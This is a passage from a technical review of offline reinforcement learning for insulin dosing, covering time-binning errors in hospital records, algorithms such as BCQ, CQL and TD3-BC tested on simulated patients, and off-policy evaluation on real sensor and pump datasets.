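Doctors and nurses don't make decisions at regular intervals, but researchers usually divide hospital records into equal time slots, called bins, and average what happened in each. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used data resampled this way.

Frost and colleagues measured the effect using MIMIC-IV records from one US hospital, covering 12,238 intensive-care patients who received continuous insulin infusions. When staff raised the infusion after a reading above 180 mg/dl, they typically did so within 14 minutes. Two events 14 minutes apart fall into the same one-hour bin 77% of the time and the same four-hour bin 94% of the time.

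Grouping data into time bins can reverse cause and effect. The recommended method pairs the average dose in each bin with the glucose from the bin before. Suppose glucose reaches 250 mg/dL at 10:05 and a nurse raises the infusion at 10:19. With one-hour bins, the record pairs the higher dose with the normal glucose from before 10:00 and puts the high reading after the dose, as if the insulin had caused it. The researchers found this reversal in more than 70% of such pairs, and more often with wider bins.

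They then tested the consequences on 30 virtual patients. An online program, which they stopped short of its best performance, played the part of a competent but imperfect clinician. It set the basal infusion, and each setting stayed in force for a random time between 10 minutes and two hours. This gave 10 million ten-minute steps of data, which they prepared in four ways:

- unprocessed, with the actual time of each decision
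- interpolated, so that a dose held for an hour counts as six separate decisions
- averaged over two-hour bins
- averaged over four-hour bins

The study trained each of three offline algorithms 50 times on each version and tested the resulting policies in the simulator. One algorithm imitates the recorded doses. The other two, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, are designed to improve on those doses without departing far from them.

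Both of those algorithms clearly beat the simulated clinician when they learned from unprocessed data. Every policy learned from four-hour bins did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies learned from the unprocessed data. The usual check on recorded data did not reveal this problem, because it predicted returns for policies from binned data that were 1.5 to 3 times better than they achieved in the simulator.

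This is strong evidence against training on one schedule and dosing on another, but it doesn't isolate the effect of deciding less often. In the tests, decisions came every ten minutes or at random intervals of up to two hours, so a policy trained on four-hour bins never ran on the schedule it had learned. With γ at 0.99 per step, the horizon is also about 17 hours for ten-minute steps but nearly 17 days for four-hour bins, although each simulated run lasted two days at most. Some of the performance loss may come from this difference in horizon rather than from the averaging. The random timing is also artificial, since real staff act sooner when a patient gets worse.

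Interpolating the record into shorter steps kept cause and effect in order but produced worse policies than the unprocessed data, even in tests that allowed a new dose every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that more decisions create more chances to reach situations missing from the record, where one mistake leads to another.

Their alternative is a *semi-Markov* decision process, which keeps the actual time between decisions. If a dose stays in force for Δt steps, the program learns from:

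r + γ^Δt · V(s′)

Here r is the discounted sum of the rewards during that time, and V(s′) is the value of the state at the next decision. V(s′) is discounted more heavily when the gap between decisions is longer.

Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, turned the MIMIC-IV records into a public dataset for offline reinforcement learning, with 376,310 decisions from 12,209 intensive-care patients. They treat each glucose measurement as a decision, because that is when staff would be most likely to ask a program for advice. The action is whether staff left the infusion alone, stopped it or changed its rate between 5 minutes before the measurement and 30 minutes after it. This includes decisions to do nothing, which hospital records don't normally list.

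The researchers trained implicit and conservative Q-learning with two kinds of discounting, 0.95 per decision and 0.999 per minute. The two match when decisions are 51 minutes apart. Per-decision discounting reduces the weight of later rewards by the same amount whether a nurse checks again after 15 minutes, as in a crisis, or after four hours. The kind of discounting changed the estimated results for both algorithms, and implicit Q-learning with per-minute discounting scored best.

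These are estimates from the records, and no patient received the recommended doses. The dataset also has limited relevance to managing type 1 diabetes at home, because the patients were critically ill, many had no diabetes diagnosis, and their insulin went straight into a vein, where it acts much faster than under the skin.

### Learning from a delayed effect

With five-minute steps, a dose has almost no effect on the next glucose reading, so ordinary Q-learning needs many updates to propagate the penalty for low blood glucose back to the dose that caused it.

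Wang and Gu (2024), in *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined two ways of dealing with this. They first add a running total of past insulin to the state, called the effective action:

effective action now = λ · (effective action at the last step) + last dose

With λ = 0.95, a dose loses half its weight in about 14 steps. Like insulin on board, this weighting lets the program account for earlier doses that are still working. It represents how long insulin lasts but not the delay before it starts working, because each dose counts most at the step right after it.

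They also use multi-step learning, which adds up 16 actual rewards before relying on an estimate:

r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γ¹⁵·r₁₆ + γ¹⁶·max Q(s₁₆, a)

With 16-step returns, low blood glucose 12 steps after a dose affects the estimate for that dose in a single update. At the simulator's default of three minutes a step, 16 steps cover 48 minutes, which is still less time than rapid-acting insulin takes to peak. Another drawback in offline learning is that the 16 rewards also depend on the next 15 recorded doses, which the new policy might not have chosen.

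Wang and Gu tested their program on one virtual adult, and glucose was in the target range for 85.62% of the test time. That figure overstates how well the program controlled glucose, because each run ended as soon as glucose went below 70 or above 200 mg/dl. Nearly all the runs ended because a meal pushed glucose too high, so the average left out the worst hours after those meals. The program learned faster and scored better than the earlier method it built on, but it had no information about food and didn't learn to handle a large meal.

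### When a slow decision is the right one

People who inject basal insulin usually do so once or twice a day, so a new basal dose every five minutes would not help them. They also need to wait before judging a change. *Insulin depot absorption modeling and pharmacokinetic simulation with insulin glargine 300 U/mL* estimates that insulin levels take about three days to settle after a switch between two strengths of glargine.

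*Titration of Long-Acting Insulin Using Continuous Glucose Monitoring and Smart Insulin Pens* (El Fathi, Fabris and Breton, 2022) tested dose changes every three days on 100 virtual adults over 120 days. Half began with a basal dose 50% too high and half with one 50% too low. The algorithm, which doesn't use reinforcement learning, fits a model of the patient to sensor readings and insulin records, removes the meals and boluses from the model, and looks for the basal dose that gives the best glucose levels without them. It also limits the size of each dose change.

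The harder version of the test included unannounced snacks, late boluses, carbohydrate-counting errors of up to 40% and varying insulin sensitivity. The table shows results from the last 15 days of this version, alongside those of a simple rule based on a finger-prick reading before breakfast.

| | Dose never changed | Finger-prick rule | Sensor-based algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range, whole day | 57.4% | 63.9% | 63.6% |
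| Time below range, whole day | 4.6% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Time in range, midnight to 6 a.m. | 69.0% | 80.2% | 86.4% |
| Time below range, midnight to 6 a.m. | 10.7% | 9.8% | 2.6% |

Doses settled after ten changes, which took about 30 days. The algorithm and the finger-prick rule changed the dose on the same schedule, but the algorithm had sensor data for the whole night. Infrequent dose changes can evidently still benefit from frequent glucose readings. Some of the improvement also comes from the algorithm's objective, which gives extra weight to low glucose at night.

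Slow dosing did little to control glucose after meals. Under the algorithm, glucose was still above 180 mg/dL for a third of the day, because nothing adjusted the boluses. The simulator also doesn't model exercise, so the good overnight results in the table don't include any nights after an afternoon of sport.

Changing the long-acting dose may not prevent lows on nights after exercise. *No insulin degludec dose adjustment required after aerobic exercise* compared the usual dose of degludec after afternoon exercise with a dose cut by 40%, and with a dose cut by 20% and postponed to the next morning. Neither change reduced the number of lows that night. Postponing the dose led to more high glucose the next day and slightly more time below range the day after that. Degludec acts too slowly for dose changes to work well for a single workout.

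### Effects that take days to appear

A short decision interval doesn't make these slow effects any easier to learn. Insulin icodec, a basal insulin injected once a week, is an extreme case. *Insulin icodec* reports a half-life of 196 hours, so about 55% of each dose remains when the next is due. On a fixed weekly dose, the amount in the body rises toward a steady state, at which new insulin balances what the body clears (*The Basis for Weekly Insulin Therapy*). It reaches 45% of that level after the first injection, 70% after the second, 83% after the third and 91% after the fourth.

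If a program evaluated the first dose using only the first week's glucose, the dose would look too small. The program might then raise it, causing lows weeks later as the larger doses built up. With five-minute steps and γ = 0.99, a reward one week away is weighted at less than one in 600 million, so those lows would have almost no effect on how the program chose doses. A γ closer to 1 gives later rewards more weight, but it also makes learning harder, because each estimate then depends on thousands of later doses, meals and sensor errors.

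The history window causes a similar problem with exercise. If someone runs at 17:00 and glucose drops at 02:00, a policy with four hours of history has no record of the run. Shi's tests of longer windows stopped at ten hours, but delayed lows can occur over 28 hours. A 28-hour history of five-minute readings and doses would contain 672 numbers, compared with the 96 that Fox and colleagues used. A single number for the amount of exercise in the past day would be much easier to learn from, provided the training data included exercise.

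Another option is to use two learned policies that act at different intervals. A program like Daskalaki and colleagues' could still adjust the patient's settings once a day, with a longer history and horizon. A second policy would replace the ordinary dosing rules and respond to meals every few minutes.

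## Offline algorithms tested on simulated patients

Offline learning can also set doses every few minutes, as a pump does, and several groups have tested this in simulation. A controller doses a virtual patient, an offline algorithm learns a policy from the resulting record, and the researchers then test that policy in the simulator. The main obstacle is distributional shift, the mismatch between the situations and doses in the record and those the learned policy produces.

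Suppose glucose is 200 mg/dl, and the record for this state contains only doses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 units, with estimated Q-values of −60, −55 and −50. The neural network that represents the Q-function will also produce a value for 5 units, even though the record has no data for that dose. If the network extends this linear trend, the value is −15, and 5 units looks like the best dose by far. In the average virtual adult, 5 units lowers glucose by about 200 mg/dl, so this dose could be fatal, and its true value is probably thousands of points lower.

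An online program would give the 5 units and correct its estimate after the disastrous result, but an offline program gives no doses, so the error stays. The error also spreads, because the Q-learning update uses the best Q-value in the next state. If a recorded step with a reward of −4 leads to this state, the update moves that step's Q-value toward −4 + 0.99 × (−15) = −18.9. Using the Q-value of the best recorded dose instead would have given −53.5. Earlier doses that lead to this state therefore look much better than they are.

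Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error and demonstrate it on a simulated hopping robot. They trained two copies of the same algorithm on the same data, but let only one control the robot. The other did much worse in every trial. When they trained the algorithm on a record of expert behaviour, it soon chose moves the expert never made, because the record had no data to correct its high estimates of their value.

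### Staying close to the record

BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning), which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in the same paper, limits which doses the program may consider. One network learns to generate doses like those in the record for a given state. A second network can shift each dose slightly, and the program picks the one with the highest Q-value. In the example above, the first network might propose 0.6, 1.1 and 1.4 units, so the program would not use the false value for 5 units. BCQ also trains two Q-functions and favours the lower estimate, which penalises unfamiliar states.

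BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) restricts the learned policy to doses that the behaviour policy also used, but the learned policy can use them more or less often. If 95% of the recorded doses are 0.5 units and 5% are 1.5 units, BEAR can learn to give 1.5 units every time. It enforces the restriction during training by comparing doses sampled from the two policies.

CQL (conservative Q-learning) instead changes the Q-function, by adding a term to the error that training minimises. In simplified form:

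extra term = α · (average Q of the doses the policy favours − average Q of the doses in the record)

Suppose the policy favours a dose of 5 units, with an estimated value of −15, while the recorded doses have an average estimated value of −55. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) shrinks this difference of 40 during training by lowering the estimated value of 5 units and raising those of the recorded doses. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, this keeps a policy's estimated value at or below its true value. But CQL can also undervalue good doses that are rare in the record.

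Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, wanted something simpler. They took TD3, an online actor-critic algorithm, and added one term that rewards imitation, known as behavioural cloning. The result is TD3-BC, which looks for the policy π that maximises the average of:

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

Here a is the recorded dose and π(s) is the dose the policy would give in the same state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the formula for teaching because it shows in one line the central trade-off of offline learning, between improving the expected result and staying close to the data. The weight λ is a constant, 2.5 by default, divided by the average size of the Q-values. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) explains that this scaling keeps training stable.

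Suppose a pump can deliver 0 to 5 units an hour, which the algorithm rescales to −1 to 1, and the recorded rate is 0.5 units an hour. The average reward per reading in these simulations is about −8, so with γ = 0.99 a typical Q-value is around −800, and λ is 2.5/800 = 0.003125. The critic's estimates rise steadily with the dose, which is wrong for large doses.

| Basal rate (units/hour) | Rescaled dose | Estimated Q | λ · Q | Imitation penalty | Total |
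|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (recorded) | −0.8 | −800 | −2.50 | 0 | −2.50 |
| 1 | −0.6 | −780 | −2.44 | 0.04 | −2.48 |
| 2.5 | 0 | −720 | −2.25 | 0.64 | −2.89 |
| 5 | 1 | −600 | −1.88 | 3.24 | −5.12 |

The penalty changes the program's choice among these four rates from 5 units an hour to 1 unit an hour. The program would still choose 5 units only if the estimated Q for that rate were above +244, although no true Q can be above zero.

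However, the penalty is not designed for insulin. It treats a dose that is too high the same as one too low by the same amount, although too much insulin is usually more dangerous. Doubling the rate from 0.5 to 1 incurs a penalty of only 0.04, because the difference is small compared with the pump's full range. The penalty also compares doses only within the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a limit of this kind let small deviations in insulin dosing add up over many steps.

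### Learning from one virtual adult

Fox tested the offline algorithms BCQ and BEAR in the last experiments of his 2020 thesis. He generated one month, two months or two years of records by dosing one virtual adult with a standard basal-bolus rule, which represented a person managing their own diabetes. Fox describes this work as the first application of offline learning to glucose management, although the clinic-record study by Oroojeni Mohammad Javad and colleagues came out a year earlier.

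Fox also wanted to know whether an inaccurate simulator could help. He used a second virtual adult as an imperfect model of the first, and combined it with the record in a method called SABR (simulation-augmented batch reinforcement learning):

1. Pick a moment from the real patient's record and set the simulator to that state.
2. Let the current policy dose the simulated patient for about ten steps, or 50 minutes.
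3. Add those steps to the data that the offline algorithm learns from, and repeat.

The short runs keep the simulator's errors from building up. The table gives median risk on the Magni scale, where lower is better. In the "full state" columns, the program received everything in the simulator's equations, including insulin still under the skin. In the other columns, it received only the past four hours of ordinary data.

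| Method | Full state, 2 months | Full state, 2 years | Ordinary data, 1 month | Ordinary data, 2 months | Ordinary data, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect simulator only | 6.82 | 6.82 | – | – | – |
| Imitation only | 9.12 | 7.65 | 21.99 | 17.32 | 20.31 |
| BCQ | 95.42 | 76.57 | 16.71 | 18.33 | 17.33 |
| BEAR | 7.94 | 9.39 | 8.43 | 8.78 | 8.79 |
| BCQ with simulator | 6.54 | 9.13 | 18.08 | 28.97 | 30.73 |
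| BEAR with simulator | 5.52 | 5.94 | 8.31 | 10.49 | 9.93 |
| Online learning on the right patient | 3.58 | 3.58 | 7.83 | 7.83 | 7.83 |

BEAR's result with ordinary data is the most encouraging. From one month of records, it came within 0.6 points of a program that had learned by trial and error on the patient. BCQ failed badly with the full state. Its risk of 95 is what a patient would score if glucose stayed at about 550 mg/dl, or at about 37 mg/dl. Fox doesn't explain the failure. If he kept the dose scale of his online experiments, BCQ's permitted shift of 5% would be about twice the basal rate at every step, which is large for an algorithm meant to stay close to the recorded doses.

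When the program was given the full state, training only on a simulator of a different patient scored 6.82, better than the 7.94 for BEAR trained on the target patient's own record. Combining the two did better still. This probably overstates the benefit of a simulator, because both virtual adults follow the same equations, whereas a simulator of a real person would have the wrong ones. With ordinary data, the program first had to estimate the simulator's hidden state. Fox trained that step on the different patient too, and most of the benefit disappeared.

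Imitation got much worse with ordinary data, possibly because the basal-bolus rule doses for announced meals and the program's state may have left them out. If so, the program had no input that would explain why the rule gave a large dose at one moment and none at the next. Fox says that this version of the state contained carbohydrates and insulin, but his earlier experiments used glucose and insulin.

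More data often led to worse results, which Fox did not expect. BEAR's risk rose from 7.94 to 9.39 when the data covered two years instead of two months. The experiment used only one virtual patient, so it's hard to say whether the problem is general or specific to this experiment.

### Thirty virtual patients

Emerson and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*. For each of the 30 patients in simglucose, they tuned a PID controller to earn the highest reward over ten days. The controller then set basal insulin for 100,000 three-minute steps, or 208 days. BCQ, CQL and TD3-BC each learned a separate policy for every patient from that patient's own record. (*GUIDE* (2026), a later study of reinforcement learning in type 1 diabetes, cites this work as evidence that offline learning can use "retrospective data", but all of the records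 were simulated.)

An offline algorithm has little to compare if the controller always gives the same dose in the same situation, so the researchers added noise to the basal doses. The noise drifted slowly, keeping doses above or below the controller's dose for a while, because independent noise at every step would mostly have cancelled out before the insulin took effect. A fixed formula set the meal boluses, and the researchers added a 10% error to the carbohydrate estimates it used.

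The researchers trained each algorithm three times per patient and tested every policy in three ten-day runs. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation of glucose divided by mean glucose, and the recommended limit is 36%.

| Controller | Time in range | Time below range | Coefficient of variation | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 61.6% | 0.4% | 33.5% | −49,077 |
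| BCQ | 65.8% | 1.0% | 35.1% | −41,034 |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% | 30.3% | −45,259 |
| TD3-BC | 65.3% | 0.2% | 33.3% | −37,955 |

TD3-BC increased time in range by 3.7 percentage points over PID, or about 53 minutes a day, without causing more lows. BCQ increased it slightly more, but patients spent two and a half times as long with low glucose as under PID, though still far below the 4% limit. CQL, which dosed most cautiously, nearly eliminated lows but left glucose above 180 mg/dl almost 44% of the time, compared with 38% under PID.

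The next table gives time in range by age, with time below range in brackets.

| | PID | BCQ | CQL | TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 65.8% (0.0%) | 72.6% (0.1%) | 62.5% (0.0%) | 70.0% (0.1%) |
| Adolescents | 60.6% (0.1%) | 64.9% (1.6%) | 56.1% (0.1%) | 62.0% (0.1%) |
| Children | 54.2% (1.7%) | 56.9% (1.2%) | 44.2% (0.3%) | 60.1% (0.3%) |

TD3-BC was the only offline algorithm to earn a higher reward than PID in every age group. It helped children most, raising their time in range by 5.9 percentage points and cutting their time below range from 1.7% to 0.3%. Adolescents' time in range rose by only 1.4 points. In adults, BCQ achieved 2.6 points more time in range than TD3-BC without more lows.

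On average, all four controllers fell short of the usual 70% target for time in range. Emerson and colleagues note that the target is 60% for people under 25. TD3-BC narrowly met that lower target for adolescents and children, and it reached 70.0% for adults.

TD3-BC cut risk by 23% compared with PID in the overall results, but by only 6% in the results by age group. The two should match, because each of the three age groups had ten patients and the overall reward should equal the average of the group rewards. For TD3-BC the two figures are fairly close, at −37,955 overall and −36,871 averaged across the groups, but for PID they are −49,077 and −39,221. The gain in time in range is nearly the same in both sets of results.

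### How much of the gain comes from learning

TD3-BC's state included estimates of the carbohydrate still being absorbed and of insulin on board, while PID used only glucose. When a virtual patient ate 60 grams of carbohydrate, the learned policy could respond at once, but PID had to wait for glucose to rise. Emerson and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference. They also count the ability to use such extra information as an advantage of reinforcement learning, because a program can use new kinds of data, such as exercise readings, without anyone writing rules for them.

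That is a real advantage, but the comparison can't show how much the learning contributed. Engineers can add a meal term to a PID controller, and predictive controllers already use meal announcements, but the study tested neither. It also didn't test a policy that only imitated the recorded doses using the same information, which would have shown how much the Q-function added.

The meal boluses also left plenty of room for improvement. The formula used a target of 144 mg/dl and corrected high glucose only if the patient had eaten nothing for about three hours. Under PID, glucose was above range 38% of the time and almost never low, so most of these patients were probably getting too little insulin. In a separate test, the virtual patients overestimated the carbohydrates in every meal by 20% or 40%, which led to larger boluses, and time in range went up under both controllers. A doctor who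 saw this pattern would probably change the carbohydrate ratio first, which would leave less for a better basal policy to correct.

The researchers kept the algorithms' original settings instead of tuning them to the task, because trying alternatives on a real patient would itself be an experiment. They also tested the policy from the end of training instead of the best saved version. None of the offline policies failed in testing, while the online learner failed in 13.3% of its runs.

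Rare failures could still have gone undetected, because each algorithm was tested in only 270 runs in total. Fox and colleagues' transferred policy failed in 0.22% of its runs, and a policy with that failure rate would complete 270 runs without a failure about 55% of the time.

### Less data, bad readings and irregular meals

Emerson and colleagues chose TD3-BC for a series of harder tests. It already beat PID with about 100 days of records, but its time in range was poor with only 21. A hundred days of sensor and pump data is realistic to collect from one person, and many people have more.

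Missing readings reduced performance more. When the researchers made the sensor drop out once or twice a day for up to half an hour, TD3-BC's time in range fell by 7.3 points, although it stayed at least 2.8 points ahead of PID. They had filled each gap with the target glucose value to stop PID from giving large doses without data, so the learned policy received an on-target reading whenever the sensor failed, with nothing to mark it as false. A separate input that flags missing readings might prevent much of this drop.

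When the virtual patients overestimated the carbohydrates in their meals by 40%, TD3-BC's time below range was 0.6 percentage points lower than PID's. The researchers chose 40% because a study of real carbohydrate counting had found overestimates averaging that size. TD3-BC could compensate by reducing basal insulin after the bolus, but it could not undo a bolus that was much too large.

The policy also worked with irregular meals, keeping time in range at least 3.7 points above PID's whether mealtimes were fixed or varied with a standard deviation of up to an hour. Fixed mealtimes with no snacks raised the policy's time in range by 6.4 points, but time below range also rose by 0.2 points. Emerson and colleagues suspect that such regular eating produces too little variety in the data. Glucose might be easy to control on most days in a person with steady habits, but the data would contain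 few examples of days when a meal is hours late.

In the last test, pressure on the sensor caused false low readings once or twice a day, up to 30 mg/dl below the true value. TD3-BC's time in range was at least 5.9 percentage points above PID's. The simulated false lows occurred at random times, but in real patients they are common during sleep, so a policy given the time of day might do even better.

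### Other algorithms and other records

CQL did much better in the study by Frost and colleagues, where it beat the simulated clinician, but the conditions were also much easier. CQL learned from about 190 years of pooled records, and the clinician performed at only 70 to 80% of its best, which left room to improve. Frost and colleagues also tuned CQL's settings beforehand and used simulated tests to decide when to stop training. CQL's weak results in Emerson and colleagues' study may therefore be due more to a small record and untuned settings than to a flaw in the method.

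Viroonluecha, Egea-Lopez and Santa (2023), in *Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Level Control*, tested Trajectory Transformer. Much like a language model, it learns to predict the next item in a long sequence of states, doses and rewards. It then searches for a continuation with a high predicted reward, rather than learning a Q-function in the usual way. According to Viroonluecha's thesis, *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, the researchers tested two offline algorithms, varying how the training data was produced, the kind of runs it contained, the quality of the dosing and the amount of data. Trajectory Transformer matched both PID and an online program trained with proximal policy optimisation. The thesis doesn't report the same result for the other algorithm.

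Matching these controllers without trial and error on the patient would be useful, but the results depend heavily on where the training records come from. In an earlier paper of the same name, the group suggested that its online programs could generate high-reward records for offline learning, possibly mixed with data from real patients. Such records exist only for simulated patients, because the online program must first be trained by trial and error. An algorithm that learns well from them might do worse with a real person's record, where the dosing is less skilled and many of the reasons for it are missing.

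### Learning what a patient prefers

People with diabetes differ in what they want from a controller. One may accept more highs to avoid any lows at night, while another wants the tightest control possible. Commercial controllers offer settings for this, but users have to work out which setting produces the result they want. In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, Emerson and colleagues propose that patients mark their own past data instead. Their method, PAINT, has three steps:

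1. The patient draws a line under a stretch of past glucose data, from −1 where the result was far from what they want to +1 where it was close. A network learns to predict these scores and labels the rest of the record.
2. TD3-BC trains a cautious policy on the Magni risk function.
3. A second round of TD3-BC trains on the patient's scores, but the penalty now measures the distance from the cautious policy's dose instead of the recorded dose.

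The patient can raise λ with a slider to give their preferences more weight, or lower it to keep the policy closer to the cautious version.

The researchers tested PAINT on three virtual patients, one from each age group, using records from a PID controller. No real patients took part, and all the labels came from simple formulas. For comparison, the researchers adjusted the PID controller's target to pursue the same three goals.

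| Goal | PID reward | PAINT reward |
|---|---|---|
| More time in range | −34,489 | −24,180 |
| Less time below range | −23,320 | −23,420 |
| Steadier glucose | −25,220 | −21,480 |

PAINT did better than PID on the chosen measure in all three cases. The paper's main result is a 15% reduction in risk, but most of that improvement comes from the first goal, increasing time in range, for which PID had to use a risky, low glucose target. When the goal was to avoid low glucose, PAINT's overall risk was no lower than PID's.

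Two further experiments were designed to use what patients know about their own lives. In one, the labels rewarded extra basal insulin in the two hours before regular meals. Time in range after meals rose from 33% to 44%, but the policy gave the extra insulin after meals instead of before them. Emerson and colleagues suggest the likely cause was that the training data contained few examples of higher doses before eating, since the PID controller's doses had varied twice as much in the two hours after a meal as in the two hours before.

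The other experiment dealt with false low readings. Its labels rewarded higher doses whenever glucose readings changed very quickly, and the policy learned to cut insulin less after a false low. Glucose became slightly steadier. But cutting insulin less after a fast drop could be dangerous outside the simulator, where the drop may be real. The virtual patients never exercise, so the test didn't include real drops caused by exercise. A patient who labelled only the false lows would give better information, but the policy would still need some way to distinguish them from real ones.

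PAINT needed only about 1,000 labelled readings, or two days of data, to improve each measure. It still improved time in range when the researchers reversed 80% of the labels. They present this as a safety feature, since labelling mistakes would do little harm. But labels reversed at that rate on balance ask for the opposite of what the patient wants, so a policy that still improves time in range is mostly following the cautious policy and the record. It would probably also fail to act on some sensible requests.

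### Dependence on the demonstrator, and safety in use

A policy learned offline can dose better than the controller that produced its training records, but poor records still limit its performance. Emerson and colleagues also trained TD3-BC on records from badly tuned PID controllers, using the settings that ranked 10th and 20th in their search. The policy trained on the 20th-ranked controller's records had 3.9 percentage points more time in range than that controller and 4.7 points less time below range. But compared with a policy trained on the best controller's records, it had 13.2 points less time in range and 8.1 points more time below range. Its patients would therefore have had low glucose roughly 8% of the time, about twice the recommended limit.

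The people with the poorest glucose control have the most to gain from a better policy, but their records are the worst to learn from. Emerson and colleagues propose starting from a general policy and adapting it to the individual. That might help, as might pooling records from many patients, but neither would provide data on doses that nobody in the pool had tried.

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a basic form of BCQ always does at least as well as the behaviour policy in a very simple setting. The proof assumes that there is a finite number of states, that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that the program starts from a state in the record. A person with diabetes doesn't meet these conditions, since the same dose at the same glucose reading can have different effects on different days.

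Offline policies can be erratic even when their average results are good. Fujimoto and Gu ran each finished policy ten times on a set of simulated robot tasks. Policies trained online performed about equally well each time, but those from every offline algorithm they tested, including TD3-BC, sometimes did far worse than their average. Results also varied a lot with the exact point at which training stopped. Fujimoto and Gu suspect distributional shift is the cause, since the offline policies never controlled the robot during training.

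Fox and colleagues tested saved versions of their policies in simulation. A clinic couldn't do this on a real patient, so it would have to choose a policy from recorded data alone, using off-policy evaluation.

Emerson and colleagues say they can't guarantee what TD3-BC will do in a given situation, even after thousands of simulated days. PAINT has the same weakness. The 2025 paper calls its cautious policy "verifiably safe", but the only evidence of its safety is good simulated results. That policy comes from TD3-BC trained on the Magni function, much like the 2023 version. Emerson and colleagues expect such a policy to work best as one part of a device, with separate safeguards that block harmful doses.

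A person's need for insulin also changes over the years, so a policy trained on last year's data will gradually become outdated. Emerson and colleagues suggest retraining it periodically on the data collected while it is in use. The new data would include the outcomes of the policy's own doses, including any that the original controller never gave. Retraining could therefore correct some of the policy's false estimates, but only after the patient had received those doses.

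## Newer policies learned from sensor and pump records, and how they are scored

A policy learned from a real person's sensor and pump records has never dosed anyone. The records show what happened after the doses that the person or pump chose, but not what glucose would have been on the policy's doses. Any score for such a policy is therefore an estimate. Producing this estimate from recorded data is called off-policy evaluation.

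Many of the newer studies report time in range, which makes their estimates look like clinical trial results. The figure can come from the patient's recorded glucose, a program that predicts glucose, or a simulation. Only the recorded glucose is measured, and it reflects the patient's own dosing, not the policy's.

### Three ways to score an untried policy

**Importance weighting** uses the same kind of weights as V-learning, so moments when the patient happened to dose as the new policy would count for more. Suppose a record contains ten similar moments. The patient took a small dose at eight of them, with an average reward of −10, and a larger dose at the other two, with an average reward of −4. The patient's overall average is −8.8. If the new policy would choose the larger dose 60% of the time, each larger dose gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each small dose gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The estimate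 for the new policy is:

(8 × 0.5 × (−10) + 2 × 3 × (−4)) / 10 = −6.4

This works well for a single decision. To score a whole day, the standard method multiplies the weights of all the day's decisions, and with a dose every five minutes there are 288 of them. If the patient chose between two doses with equal probability each time, and the new policy chooses one of them 60% of the time, each weight is either 1.2 or 0.8. A typical day's product is then about 0.003, while a day on which the patient always chose the policy's more likely dose would get a weight of about 6 × 10²². A few rare days with very large weights therefore dominate the average. In this example, it takes roughly 80,000 recorded days to learn as much as from one day of running the policy, and OhioT1DM, the dataset most of these studies use, has about 670.

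With hourly decisions, the same calculation gives fewer than three recorded days for each day of running the policy. Schedules with less frequent dosing decisions are therefore much easier to score, but they control glucose worse.

Importance sampling also requires an estimate of how likely the patient was to take each dose. This probability is hard to estimate when doses can take any value, and a policy that gives one exact dose in each situation will almost never match the recorded dose. In *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, a preprint of their simulated trial, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) call importance sampling "problematic" for continuous doses and use another method.

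**Fitted Q-evaluation** learns a Q-function for one fixed policy, π, from the recorded steps:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′))

This method differs from Q-learning only in valuing the next state by the dose the policy would give there instead of the best dose. A network or other statistical model fits these targets repeatedly until the values settle. The policy's score is the average of Q(s, π(s)) over a set of starting states.

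The score is in units of reward, so it measures time in range only if the reward does. With γ = 0.99 and one point for each reading in range, a score of 70 would mean that about 70% of readings were in range, with most of the weight on the next several hours.

This method avoids the exploding weights, but it can repeat the extrapolation errors made in training. If the policy learned to prefer an untried dose because one network overestimated its value, a second network trained on the same data may overestimate it too. Badly processed data can have a similar effect. Frost and colleagues found that fitted Q-evaluation overrated the policies they trained on binned data, and they suggest this happened because it relied on the same distorted record of events as the policies. It was reasonably accurate on unbinned records.

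**Running the policy in a model of the patient** is the most direct way to score it. Researchers fit a model to one person's record, use the policy to choose the simulated doses, and count the simulated readings in range. The model has to predict glucose correctly after doses the patient never took. A close match with recorded glucose doesn't show that it can, because the record contains only the doses the patient took.

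None of the three methods can correct for information missing from the record. For example, unlogged snacks tend to make all three overrate larger doses.

### What is in the records

*Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* describes the 12 people in OhioT1DM as experienced pump users aged 20 to 80. They wore Medtronic 530G or 630G pumps and Enlite sensors, and logged meals, exercise, sleep, work and stress on a phone. The first six also wore a wristband that recorded heart rate and steps, while the later six wore one that recorded skin temperature and movement but not heart rate. The public files don't include body mass index.

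Basal insulin on these pumps follows a preset daily schedule unless the user sets a temporary rate. A person's record may therefore show nearly the same basal rate at 3 a.m. on most nights, which leaves a learning algorithm few other rates to compare. Emerson and colleagues avoided this problem by adding noise to their simulated basal doses, but researchers can't vary the doses in a real record because they have already been given.

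AZT1D, a newer dataset from Mayo Clinic Arizona, covers 25 adults for about 44 days each. They used automated insulin delivery systems, which adjusted their basal rates as their glucose changed. This variation gives a program more to learn from, and the dataset includes the glucose readings behind many of the adjustments. It still doesn't fully record why people took boluses. *GUIDE*, which uses this dataset, reports gaps or inconsistencies in some food logs.

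### Scores for slow policies

Statisticians have often used OhioT1DM to demonstrate new methods. *Statistical Inference of the Value Function for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addresses how uncertain a policy's estimated value is, a question many later studies skip. It divides the records of six people into three-hour intervals, giving about 450 decisions per person, and concludes that reinforcement learning could improve some patients' health.

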